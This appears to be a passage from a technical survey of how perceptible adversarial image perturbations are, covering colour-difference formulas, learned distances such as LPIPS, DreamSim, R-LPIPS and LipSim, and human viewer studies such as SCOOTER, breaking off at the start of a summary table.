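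CIELAB is less accurate than CIEDE2000. It gives the blue change on the green patch a distance of 2.2, more than four times the CIEDE2000 value, so a CIELAB limit would rule out many of the larger changes that vivid colours can hide. It is still a large improvement on RGB. Bassett and colleagues change each channel of pure blue by 0.2 in turn and report CIELAB distances of 3.04 for red, 17.23 for green and 76.94 for blue. The standard conversion reproduces the first two but gives about 22 for a cut in blue, so 76.94 looks like an error. Even with the corrected value, the CIELAB distances for these equal RGB changes differ by a factor of about seven.

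A later attack, SSAH, penalises changes to the coarse part of an image instead of changes in colour. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, extract the coarse part with a simple wavelet transform that averages each block of 2 × 2 pixels. A checkerboard that raises and lowers alternate pixels by 8 levels does not change those averages, so it is not penalised.

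On ImageNet, SSAH had a smaller ℓ2 length than PerC-AL (1.81 against 4.35) and changed the coarse part of the image far less (0.06 against 1.59), as it was designed to do. It also did better on FID, which compares a neural network's internal features for two sets of images (3.90 against 11.56). The comparison did not include colour difference, and none of these scores shows whether PerC-AL's larger changes are easier to see, because PerC-AL is meant to hide large changes in colours where they are less noticeable.

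The same paper shows that a colour attack can perform poorly under an ℓ∞ limit. With changes limited to 8 levels, PerC-AL lowered the accuracy of a defended CIFAR-10 network only from 89.98% to 89.80%, while C&W lowered it to 60.60%. Without that limit, PerC-AL's largest changes on CIFAR-10 averaged about 46 levels, so the limit probably excluded most of the changes it relies on.

### Recolouring in plain sight

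Some attacks make visible colour changes and aim only to keep the picture looking natural. ColorFool (2020) divides a photograph into regions, keeps people, sky, water and plants in plausible colours, and recolours the rest freely. Adversarial Color Enhancement (2020), also by Zhao, Liu and Larson, uses gradients to tune a colour filter like those in photo editors.

Attacks that apply a colour filter to the whole image belong to a different threat model. A filter that changes every pixel by a CIEDE2000 difference of 10 has a pooled score of 2,990 on a 299 × 299 image, about 90 times PerC-C&W's average, yet a viewer without the original may find nothing wrong with the result. In their 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues left such methods aside because a global colour shift gives the attacker few ways to vary the image, which tends to weaken the attack. PerC-AL, by comparison, can change each of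 the 89,401 pixels differently.

### What the colour formula leaves out

The CIE's committee fitted CIEDE2000 to 3,657 pairs of single-colour samples. Luo noted in 2002 that the formula lacked the parts needed to compare pictures. Summing the colour differences over pixels does not add those parts, so several of Wang and Bovik's objections to MSE also apply to D.

Neither MSE nor D depends on how the pixels are arranged, and the sign of a change hardly affects D. On a mid-grey picture, raising every pixel by 8 levels gives a difference of about 2.9 per pixel, and raising or lowering each pixel by 8 at random gives about 3.0. Unlike MSE, D depends on each pixel's original colour, but it does not depend on whether the surroundings are smooth or busy.

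Per-pixel colour difference also overstates the visibility of fine patterns. A checkerboard that alternately raises and lowers mid-grey pixels by 6 levels gives a difference of more than 2 at every pixel, which the usual scale describes as visible at a glance. *Understanding SSIM* judged the same pattern almost invisible, since the eye blends neighbouring pixels. Conversely, a faint stain spread over hundreds of pixels may be easier to see than its per-pixel value suggests. Small shifts of the image also give large distances, as they do under MSE.

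The lightness weight, S_L, is also a problem in photographs. It is smallest at mid-grey, and Luo suggests that this may come from the experiments' backgrounds, since people see small differences best when the samples are close to the background in lightness. In a photograph, the background of a dark pixel is usually other dark pixels.

Zhao and colleagues reply that colour distance can work alongside methods based on structure. They measure the standard deviation of the pixel values in each 3 × 3 square, scale it to a number σ between 0 and 1, and multiply each pixel's colour difference by 1 − σ before pooling. A difference of 2 then counts as 0.4 where σ is 0.8, and as 2 where the colour is uniform. In their example, the weighting moves changes from smooth areas to detailed ones. Bassett and colleagues similarly use an edge detector to reduce each pixel's limit α where the picture is smooth.

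Both methods account for texture, but not for the arrangement or sign of the changes. Zhao and colleagues show example images for the combination but give no measurements, and they leave a fuller study to later work. They argue that the two approaches complement each other, because texture-based methods have trouble with smooth surfaces, where colour distance allows larger changes if the surface is vivid. Neither approach hides changes well on a smooth, greyish wall. Raising blue by 15 levels on mid-grey gives a CIEDE2000 difference of 7.7, about 16 times the value for the same change on the green patch. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that neither their attacks nor the RGB ones perform well in such areas.

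## Learned perceptual distance and its own weakness to attack

Researchers designed the SSIM and CIEDE2000 formulas to imitate particular parts of human vision, and each leaves out much of what the other covers. A learned distance instead compares the internal measurements that a trained image classifier makes of each picture. There are thousands of these, roughly of edges and colours in the early layers and of textures and parts of objects in the later ones. Two pictures that look alike to people usually produce similar measurements. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) used this to build LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. However, attackers can fool a distance built from a classifier, just as they can fool the classifier itself.

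### How LPIPS compares two images

The most common version of LPIPS uses five layers of AlexNet. Each layer's output is a grid of positions, with a list of numbers called channels at each position. The first layer has 64 channels and the fifth has 256. The calculation takes four steps:

1. Run both images through the network and keep the outputs of the five layers.
2. At each position, scale the list of channel values to length 1.
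3. Subtract one image's list from the other's, multiply each channel's difference by a weight, and add up the squares.
4. Average over the positions in each layer, then add the five layers together.

In symbols, with aₗₚ for the scaled list at position p of layer l, Nₗ for the number of positions and ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry,

d(x, x′) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (aₗₚ − a′ₗₚ)‖₂²

Suppose a layer has one position and two channels, with values (3, 4) for one image and (4, 3) for another. Scaling each pair to unit length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). With both weights at 1, the distance is the sum of the squared differences, 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. An image that produced (6, 8) would be at distance 0 from the first, because scaling preserves only the proportions between channels.

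With AlexNet, the distance uses 1,152 weights, one per channel. Zhang and colleagues fitted them to human choices and did not allow negative values, since a larger difference in some feature should never reduce the distance between two images. About half the weights ended at zero, including nearly 80% of those in the first layer.

### Agreement with human choices

The human choices come from BAPPS, a collection of about 484,000 judgements. Each viewer looked at a patch of 64 × 64 pixels and two distorted copies, and picked the copy closer to the original, taking about three seconds on average. Some distortions were standard, such as noise, blur, shifts and compression, and others came from neural networks. A separate part of the test used the output of real programs that enlarge, deblur or add colour to pictures. A small extra network predicted the viewers' choice from the two distances,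 and training adjusted the weights to improve the prediction.

The score is the average share of viewers who agree with the measure. If four of five viewers chose the first copy, a measure that also chooses it scores 80% for that comparison. Guessing scores 50%, and a typical person scores only 73.9% because viewers often disagree.

| Measure | Artificial distortions | Real programs | All test sets |
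|---|---|---|---|
| A typical person | 82.6% | 69.5% | 73.9% |
| AlexNet, fitted weights | 78.7% | 65.3% | 69.8% |
| AlexNet, equal weights | 76.8% | 65.0% | 68.9% |
| Untrained network | 70.6% | 61.1% | 64.3% |
| ℓ2 | 68.9% | 60.3% | 63.2% |
| SSIM | 69.7% | 59.8% | 63.1% |

LPIPS closes about five-sixths of the gap between the score from guessing and a typical person's score, and ℓ2 closes a little over half. Most of the improvement comes from training AlexNet to classify photographs, and the fitted weights add less than a percentage point. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted the whole of AlexNet to fit the human choices, its score rose on artificial distortions but fell from 65.3% to 64.3% on the output of real programs.

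The comparison somewhat disadvantages SSIM, which was not designed for the shifts and warps in BAPPS. On an older collection of rated images, AlexNet's features nearly matched the best traditional measure.

Choosing the closer of two damaged patches is also a different task from noticing that a picture has changed. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which viewers saw two patches for a second each and said whether they were the same. The measures that did well on one test generally did well on the other, with a correlation of 0.928. This correlation is stronger evidence for using LPIPS to limit an attack than the scores in the table are.

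### Attacks inside the LPIPS ball

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, wanted a threat model that contained every change people cannot see. No one can compute that set, so they used LPIPS in its place. Their version sets all the weights to 1 and takes the square root of the total:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

where φ(x) is the list of all the scaled channel values, each divided by the square root of the number of positions in its layer. A distance of 0.5 on this scale is 0.25 on Zhang and colleagues' scale with equal weights, a difference that is easy to miss when papers quote "LPIPS".

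The ball is round in the space of features, but in the space of pixels it has an irregular shape with no formula for the nearest point. The attacker therefore needs substitutes for both parts of PGD. Let J be the table of how strongly each feature responds to each pixel, and g the gradient of the loss. The best small step is proportional to

(JᵀJ)⁻¹ g

If two pixels affect the loss equally but the features respond ten times as strongly to the second, the step moves the second pixel only a hundredth as far. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, JᵀJ has more than 22 billion entries. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid writing it out by approximating the step with five iterations of the conjugate gradient method, which only needs to multiply JᵀJ by one vector at a time.

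They tried two ways of bringing the image back into the ball. Bisection shrinks the whole perturbation until the distance is about ε. Newton's method moves the image in the direction that reduces the distance fastest, by an amount estimated from how far the distance exceeds ε, and usually needs two or three rounds. The step and the return to the ball together make up their first attack, perceptual PGD (PPGD).

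Their second attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), puts off the projection until the end. It maximises

L(x′, y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

so leaving the ball has a cost but staying inside it has none. The attack starts with λ = 0.01 and multiplies it by ten after any run that ends outside the ball, for five runs in all.

As with the Wasserstein ball, the projection method affects how robust a network appears. Against one adversarially trained network, PPGD left 45.2% accuracy with bisection and 28.7% with Newton's method, while LPA left 4.2% and 2.4% respectively. These attacks used AlexNet to compute the distance. When they used the network under attack instead, bisection gave the stronger attacks, so neither method is reliably better.

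### Perceptual adversarial training

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses the method of Mądry and colleagues but replaces the ℓp ball with an LPIPS ball. To save time, it runs LPA once and skips the final projection, so some training images lie outside the ball. The distance can be computed with AlexNet or with the network being trained. If it is computed with the network being trained, the ball changes shape during training.

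Laidlaw and colleagues tested the networks on five attacks that PAT had not used. Two were ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. The other three were a JPEG attack, which alters the numbers a JPEG file stores; StAdv, which bends the image slightly; and ReColorAdv, which shifts its colours. The next table gives accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The "all five" column counts only images that the network labels correctly under every attack.

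| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | Bending | Recolouring | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| PAT, AlexNet's distance | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% | 1.6% |
| PAT, own distance | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

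PAT's advantage over ℓ2 training is almost entirely against bending and recolouring, the changes that ℓp norms measure worst. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that equally visible changes of different types have similar LPIPS distances but very different ℓp distances. An ℓp ball large enough to include all of them would be too large to train on.

On CIFAR-10, the best network trained directly on several attacks kept 21.4% accuracy against all of them. PAT with its own distance kept 21.9% and took about a quarter of the training time. PAT with AlexNet's distance reached 27.8%, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 71.6%, compared with 84.0% for the network trained on several attacks.

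Some of PAT's gains may come from training on larger image changes. On CIFAR-10, the version that uses AlexNet's distance kept 64.5% accuracy against bending, compared with 53.9% for a network trained on bending alone. The bending-only network reached 76.1% when Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the bending budget in training.

PAT makes networks more robust to several attacks it never used, each limited to a narrower set of changes. But the networks are not robust throughout the LPIPS ball that PAT trains against. In the last column of the ImageNet-100 table, LPA still fools them on nearly every image within the LPIPS budget of 0.5.

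### How visible is a distance of 0.5?

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested whether LPIPS matches what people notice in adversarial images. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 image pairs made by seven attacks at three budgets each. As in the earlier same-or-different test, viewers saw each image for one second, with a quarter-second blank between the two. Viewers called 4.1% of identical pairs different, which is the baseline for the other figures.

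The average LPIPS distance of each group of images correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that viewers called different. AlexNet's features gave the best match, and even an untrained network did better than ℓ2.

That correlation compares group averages, and it makes a fixed LPIPS budget look like a more dependable limit than it is. With a budget of 0.5, viewers called 9% of PPGD pairs and 27% of LPA pairs different. With a budget of 1, the figures were 25% and 45%. LPA may use more of its budget than PPGD, or it may find changes that are more noticeable to people than AlexNet's features indicate. The second possibility is a problem for any learned distance, because the attacker optimises against the network that is supposed to set the limit.

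### Fooling the distance itself

A learned distance can rate an obvious change as small or a faint one as large, and attackers can easily cause the second error. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) searched for the change that moved the features furthest while altering no value by more than 0.05, or about 13 levels. Nearly all their test photographs ended up at an LPIPS distance above 0.5 from the original. They describe the changes as nearly imperceptible and, citing Laidlaw and colleagues, treat 0.5 as the point at which people see a difference. The study of viewers supports neither claim well, since most people saw no difference at a budget of 0.5, while 39% of pairs with ℓ∞ changes of only 8 levels looked different.

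Better evidence comes from DreamSim, a newer distance that combines the features of three large vision networks and compares the directions of the resulting vectors. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) attacked DreamSim on 500 photographs with an ℓ2 budget of 1. The average distance between a photograph and its altered copy rose to about 0.6, which DreamSim normally gives to pictures of different things. On a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, an ℓ2 budget of 1 allows a typical change of about two-thirds of a brightness level, too little for anyone to see.

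The opposite failure, a small distance between pictures that look nothing alike, matters when a program uses distance to recognise forbidden pictures. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, built a filter that gives each new picture the label of its nearest neighbour among 1,500 labelled ones. They then changed each colour value in pornographic images by at most 8 levels, so that the images' features moved close to those of harmless photographs. The attacker knew the network but not the 1,500 pictures. With DreamSim as the distance, the filter recognised 95.6% of the pornographic images before the attack and 5.4% after it, because most of the altered images had a harmless photograph as their nearest neighbour.

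### Retraining the weights: R-LPIPS

Some early repairs dealt with accidental changes as well as attacks. One version of LPIPS averages the distance over random transformations of the images, and another adds filters because a one-pixel shift could disrupt the original's results. R-LPIPS instead applies adversarial training to the distance. At each step, an attacker alters one of the two distorted patches to make the prediction of the viewers' choice as wrong as possible. Training then adjusts the weights of the distance but leaves AlexNet unchanged.

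Averaged over the six groups of distortions in BAPPS, ordinary LPIPS scored 69.8% without an attack and 59.9% when an attacker changed one distorted patch by up to 8 levels. R-LPIPS scored 69.2% without an attack and 62.4% with one. This 2.5-point gain under attack is small, probably because R-LPIPS only learns new weights for features that are themselves easy to disturb. Croce and colleagues later attacked the reference patch instead, with changes limited to half that size, and R-LPIPS made the right choice only 7.0% of the time. The two papers score choices differently, but a result so far below 50% means the attacker controlled most of the answers.

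The R-LPIPS paper also attacked PAT networks on CIFAR-10 with R-LPIPS in place of LPIPS, keeping the limit at 0.5. For the network trained with AlexNet's distance, this lowered accuracy from 9.8% to 0.2% under LPA and from 26.6% to 4.3% under PPGD. Accuracy fell partly because R-LPIPS gives much smaller values than LPIPS to the same adversarial images, so a limit of 0.5 allows changes that it excluded under LPIPS. Ghazanfari and colleagues judged from examples that these changes were invisible, but did not test this with viewers.

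### A provable limit: LipSim

LipSim limits how fast the distance can change. Its network is 1-Lipschitz, which means that the output never moves further than the input does, as measured by ℓ2. Each layer has this property by construction, so the whole network has it too. If f(x) is the output, scaled to length 1, the distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two outputs. For any change δ to the first image,

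|d(x + δ, z) − d(x, z)| = |⟨f(x + δ) − f(x), f(z)⟩| ≤ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂

The first inequality holds because f(z) has length 1, and the second is the Lipschitz property.

A similar argument certifies the choice of which of two copies is closer to a reference image. Suppose the copies are 0.3 and 0.5 from the reference, and their outputs are 0.8 apart. The choice is then safe against any change to the reference with an ℓ2 norm below (0.5 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.25.

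A constant output would satisfy the bound but be useless, so agreement with human judgement has to come from training. Ghazanfari and colleagues first trained LipSim to copy DreamSim's outputs, then fitted it to NIGHTS, a collection of human choices between synthetic pictures that differ in, for example, pose, colour and the number of objects. Restricting the network reduces its accuracy somewhat. The table shows the share of correct choices when an attacker changes the reference picture.

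| ℓ2 budget | DreamSim | LipSim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 85.6% |
| 0.5 | 46.3% | 82.9% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 79.8% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 72.2% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 61.8% |

The certificates cover far smaller changes. The version of LipSim with the best certificates makes provably correct choices in 66.4% of cases at an ℓ2 length of 36/255, and in 23.5% at 108/255. The larger length, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, changes each value by less than a third of a level.

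The general bound is also useful only for perturbations with a small ℓ2 length. If every value in such an image changes by 8 levels, the ℓ2 length is about 12, but LipSim's distance can never exceed 2, so the bound adds no information at ordinary ℓ∞ budgets. Most sideways shifts also have too large an ℓ2 length for the bound to give a useful guarantee.

### Distances from adversarially trained CLIP models

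Croce and colleagues made the features themselves robust by further training CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, on images with ℓ∞ changes of up to 4 levels. One method, TeCoA, trains the network to label the altered images correctly. The other, FARE, needs no labels and trains it to give an altered image the same features that the original CLIP gives the unaltered one.

The next table compares the resulting distances with earlier ones on choices between two pictures. The attacker changes each value in the reference by at most 4 levels.

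| Distance | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 26.8% |
| CLIP with TeCoA, fitted to NIGHTS | 95.0% | 87.2% | 74.7% | 29.2% |

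Adversarial training usually lowers a network's accuracy on unaltered images, but here it made CLIP's choices closer to people's, even without an attack. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses features with little meaning to people and makes the network rely more on shape, as people do. They also tried longer attacks and an attack that uses no gradients, and neither reduced the scores much further. Similar checks would have helped the early Wasserstein papers.

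The BAPPS results are much weaker. The best model chose correctly 30.2% of the time under attack, which is worse than guessing. Each BAPPS question is a choice between two damaged copies of the same patch, so their distances from the original are often close, and a small perturbation can reverse their order. Attack budgets are meant to limit this type of damage, so BAPPS is a better guide than NIGHTS to how well these distances would limit an attack.

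In the filtering test, CLIP with FARE recognised 75.0% of the altered pornographic images, compared with 4.2% for ordinary CLIP, 35.2% for R-LPIPS and 26.2% for LipSim. It also kept CLIP's accuracy of about 92% on the unaltered ones. Even with FARE, one altered image in four got past the filter or was classed as uncertain.

### LPIPS as a check on finished attacks

Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) built *RAID*, a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images. They took 24,000 images, a fifth of them real photographs, and altered each one to fool seven detectors at once. They limited the alterations with ℓ∞ and used LPIPS and SSIM only to describe how far the altered images were from the originals, reporting the average and standard deviation at each ℓ∞ budget.

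| ℓ∞ budget | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | 0.09 ± 0.07 | 0.85 ± 0.07 |
| 16 levels | 0.24 ± 0.13 | 0.63 ± 0.12 |
| 32 levels | 0.40 ± 0.16 | 0.47 ± 0.13 |

The same ℓ∞ budget produces very different LPIPS distances for different images. An image one standard deviation above the average at 8 levels has an LPIPS of 0.16, while an image one standard deviation below the average at 16 levels has 0.11.

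Eddoubi and colleagues avoid calling any of these changes imperceptible, pointing out that a low LPIPS value is evidence of low measured distortion but doesn't show that people can't see the change. The attacks on LPIPS are another reason for caution. A perturbation designed to disturb seven neural networks may also disturb AlexNet's features, so the LPIPS score of an adversarial image can be higher than its appearance warrants.

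## Human tests of whether viewers notice the change and keep the label

The direct way to check a distance measure is to show people the altered images. In most experiments, viewers try to spot the alteration. In a few, they say what the picture shows, which tests whether the change preserved the label.

### Is a small norm necessary or sufficient?

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, separated two assumptions that attack papers tend to make together. The first is that a small norm is necessary for similarity, meaning that every image that looks like the original lies within the norm budget. If this is false, attackers and defenders overlook changes that people would accept. The second is that a small norm is sufficient, meaning that every image within the budget looks like the original. If this is false, adversarial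 training can teach a model to label images differently from people.

Slightly shifted and rotated pictures had already shown that an image can look much like its original even when the change has a large norm. In each of two CIFAR-10 examples from Sharif and colleagues, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, at least one of them by 87% of the full range.

To test sufficiency, the researchers recruited 399 people in the United States and ran one study each for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Separate groups labelled the originals, ordinary adversarial examples, and images designed to mislead people as well as the network. Each person labelled 25 images, choosing from ten options. The researchers asked for labels rather than whether two images looked alike, because images can be alike in many ways. If two groups label two versions of an image differently, the versions cannot be similar, but matching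 labels only make similarity likely.

People identified handwritten digits correctly only 3% of the time after about 4% of the pixels, roughly 31 of 784, were changed. Earlier attacks had used comparable ℓ0 budgets. Sharif and colleagues stress that those attacks were not designed to mislead people, so their images may still have looked unchanged. But a budget of this size does not rule out images that people read as a different digit.

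### The change that people only just notice

People usually notice a change long before it alters what they think the picture shows. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) raised this objection to the earlier study in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* and measured directly whether people noticed changes. They also surveyed 32 papers, 27 of which limited attacks with a pixel norm. Half of the 27 used one because other papers did, a fifth assumed without evidence that it matched perception well, and the rest gave no justification.

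Their experiment used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 × 299 pixels. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change one step at a time, could go back as far as the original, and submitted the image when it first looked different. Each person did this for ten kinds of change to each photograph. Four further trials checked attention with a picture that suddenly became very noisy at step 20. Of the 68 people who enrolled, 42 responded within two steps of that point in all four, and the analysis used only their answers.

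If people judged changes by a pixel norm, every barely noticeable change to a photograph would have the same size under that norm. The table gives the median size at which viewers noticed a change, with pixel values from 0 to 255.

| Photograph | Norm | One change | Another change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | ℓ1 | One-step adversarial attack: 1,068,581 | 96 scattered pixels: 8,928 |
| Macaw | ℓ2 | PGD attack: 1,049 | Every value in the picture: 4,402 |
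| Cat | ℓ∞ | Rectangle of 8 × 12 pixels: 35 | Square of 101 × 101 pixels: 12 |
| Cat | Any | 288 scattered red values: 62 levels each | 288 red values around the eyes: 37 levels each |

The last comparison tests every norm at once. Sen and colleagues changed each of s values by the same number of levels, a, raising dark values and lowering bright ones. The size of such a change is

‖δ‖ₚ = a · s^(1/p)

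With s fixed at 288, the size of a change under any given norm with p above zero depends only on a. Viewers noticed the change around the eyes at 37 levels and the scattered one at 62, so no single size threshold fits both, whatever the value of p. ℓ0 fails too, because it ignores the strength of a change, which affected whether viewers noticed it.

The sizes are easier to interpret as changes per pixel value. The macaw has 268,203 values, so an ℓ2 length of 1,049 is a typical change of about 2 levels, with an MSE of about 4. The median viewer noticed the PGD attack on the macaw at about this size. At the same MSE, Wang and Simoncelli's viewers could not say which of two altered pictures looked better, so noticing a change is evidently easier than judging its effect on quality. Another change to the macaw pulled all the values towards mid-grey, which mostly lowers the contrast. The median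 viewer did not notice it until it reached about 8.5 levels.

The median viewer noticed the one-step attack on the panda image at an average change of about 4 levels, half the common budget of 8. About half of the viewers noticed it at a smaller change.

Sen and colleagues found that the earth mover's distance, SSIM and the features of a deep network did not fit the viewers' responses either. The ℓ3 norm was the best approximation, and the two patches on the cat may explain why. Viewers noticed the larger patch at a smaller change per pixel, so area matters, but less than it does in the ℓ2 norm. At the points where viewers noticed the patches, their ℓ∞ norms differ by a factor of 2.9, their ℓ2 norms by a factor of 3.5 and their ℓ3 norms by a factor of 1.6.

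The tests here covered different changes from those used to test LPIPS, so the poor result for network features may not conflict with the finding that LPIPS matched viewers' choices better than ℓ2 did. The LPIPS tests used noise, blur, compression and attacks on whole pictures, while many of the changes here were artificial boxes and dots, some of them a single value. Three photographs are enough to refute a rule meant to hold for every picture, but too few to establish ℓ3 as the best norm in general.

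### Detection rates at 4, 8 and 16 levels

More recent experiments use the perturbation budgets reported in attack papers. Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, showed 26 volunteers pairs of face photographs side by side, one original and one altered. Volunteers answered that the first image was altered, that the second was, or that both were the same. Each volunteer judged 30 pairs at each budget.

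| ℓ∞ budget | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 4 levels | 35.0% |
| 8 levels | 60.8% |
| 16 levels | 88.3% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that viewers could not see the change at 4 levels, because they answered correctly 35% of the time, close to the one in three expected from guessing. This conclusion depends on how unsure viewers answered. Every pair contained an altered image, so "the same" was always wrong. If unsure viewers picked at random among the three answers, only about 2 or 3% of the changes were detected. If they all answered "the same", the natural answer for someone who sees no difference, the detection rate was 35%. The published figures do not separate the two wrong answers. The ambiguity matters much less at 16 levels, where the same two assumptions give detection rates of 82% and 88%.

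A few pairs of identical photographs would have shown how often viewers claim to see a change that isn't there. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) included unaltered images in one of their two experiments in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. Viewers saw 50 single images in random order, half of them altered, and labelled each as altered or clean.

| ℓ∞ budget | Altered images identified | Clean images wrongly called altered |
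|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| 16 levels | 42.0% | 2.0% |

Viewers at 16 levels were cautious and judged only 22% of all the images to be altered, although half were. They found 42% of the altered images, but people more willing to risk a false alarm would probably have found more, so the changes to the other 58% were not necessarily invisible.

The other experiment compared four attacks, all with a budget of 16 levels. Ten people each looked at 40 images, ten from each attack, and chose the 20 that seemed most altered. The researchers told them that exactly half the images had been altered, when all of them had. Viewers picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another, and 32% and 30% from the other two.

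Because everyone had to choose half the images, the four percentages would average 50% even if nobody could see any of the changes. They therefore show how visible the attacks were relative to each other, not how often viewers detected them. The attack at 84% was much easier to see than those near 30%, although all four stayed within the same ℓ∞ limit.

Some of the difference comes from how much of the limit each attack uses. In the paper's main experiments, the two less visible attacks had a typical change of 9 to 11 levels, and the two more visible ones about 15. The size of the change cannot explain the gap between 84% and 54%, because the attack that viewers picked less often had the slightly larger typical change. How the changes are arranged must also matter, as Wang and Bovik argued about ordinary image damage.

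A fairer comparison of attacks would hold visibility constant instead of the norm. Laidlaw and colleagues did this using the answers of viewers who had judged their adversarial images. They ran each attack on a classifier trained to resist it and plotted its success rate against the share of viewers who answered correctly. At a given level of visibility, the two attacks limited by LPIPS succeeded most often.

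### SCOOTER: attacks without a pixel limit

Attacks that recolour or regenerate a whole picture don't keep pixel changes within a small limit, so only tests with human viewers can show whether the changes are imperceptible. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) introduced a standard procedure for such tests and applied it to six attacks. Its 346 participants gave 34,600 ratings, half of real photographs and half of altered ones.

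Participants must first read five colour-blindness plates correctly, since many of the attacks alter colours. They then see six pairs of images, each with one real image and one edited by hand, and must identify the edited image in at least five pairs. Participants who pass both tests rate 50 real and 50 altered images, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), with six attention checks mixed in. The images are drawn at random, so a participant might not see both versions of any picture.

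Fazlija and colleagues define an attack as imperceptible if the average rating of its images is within 0.2 points of the average for real photographs. They chose this margin by running simulations on data from the first three experiments. For each attack, they drew subsets of the participants 50 million times and recorded how much the average rating of the real photographs varied. They based the margin on the largest range. The simulations also suggested that 50 participants per attack were enough.

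The statistical test starts from the assumption that the two averages differ by more than 0.2, and the attack passes only if the data rule that out in both directions. Failing to find a difference with an ordinary test would be weaker evidence, because a small or careless study can easily miss a difference that exists.

| Attack | Method | Success against the network | Altered images | Real images | Gap |
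|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Shifts hue and saturation | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Recolours regions | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Recolours regions with realistic colours | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion model | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion model | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion model | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

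All six attacks failed the equivalence test. That alone does not prove that viewers can see a difference, but the smallest gap is more than five times the margin. Fazlija and colleagues had expected all three diffusion attacks, which use image-generating networks, to beat the colour attacks. AdvPP did, but SemAdv, a colour attack and the simplest of the six, was roughly level with ACA and ahead of DiffAttack.

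The ratings of real photographs also varied with the attack. They averaged about 0.9 to 1.0 in four experiments, but 0.59 alongside AdvPP's images and 0.72 alongside ACA's. When the altered images were harder to recognise, viewers were less sure about the real ones and took about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19. The gap between the ratings of real and altered images is therefore a better guide than the rating of the altered images alone.

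Two features of the study design probably make the attacks seem more visible than they would elsewhere. The target was a ResNet-50 trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 4 levels, and fooling it may take larger changes than fooling an ordinary network. The comprehension check also removed people who are poor at spotting edits. Neither seems likely to account for a gap of more than a full point on a five-point scale.

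Automatic scores ranked the attacks in almost the opposite order from viewers. NCF, which viewers rated worst, had the best overall score. The Fréchet distance, which is closely related to FID, was 147 for NCF and 1,865 for AdvPP (lower means a closer match). A sliced Wasserstein distance was 0.158 for both, although viewers placed them at opposite ends of the ranking.

Part of this reversal may come from the number of images. A Fréchet distance tends to be larger when it is estimated from few images, and AdvPP fooled the network on only about 240 of the 2,966 photographs, while NCF fooled it on about 2,700. The two attacks with the fewest successes also had the largest Fréchet distances. Scores that compare each altered image with its original avoid this problem, but they also agreed poorly with viewers. Of 15 such scores, the best rarely had a correlation above 0.3, and its correlation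 was close to zero for three of the attacks.

Fazlija and colleagues also gave their instructions to GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI. It flagged 89% to 95% of the altered images from four attacks, but 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's, the two attacks with the smallest gaps among human viewers. Rating a full set of images with GPT-4o costs about $5, and a study with people costs about £215. The model could catch obvious failures cheaply, but passing its check would be weak evidence that people wouldn't notice the change.

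### How the task changes the measured threshold

The experiments give quite different answers about the same nominal budget.

| Study | What viewers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sen and colleagues | Stepped between original and altered image | Median viewer noticed a one-step attack at about 4 levels |
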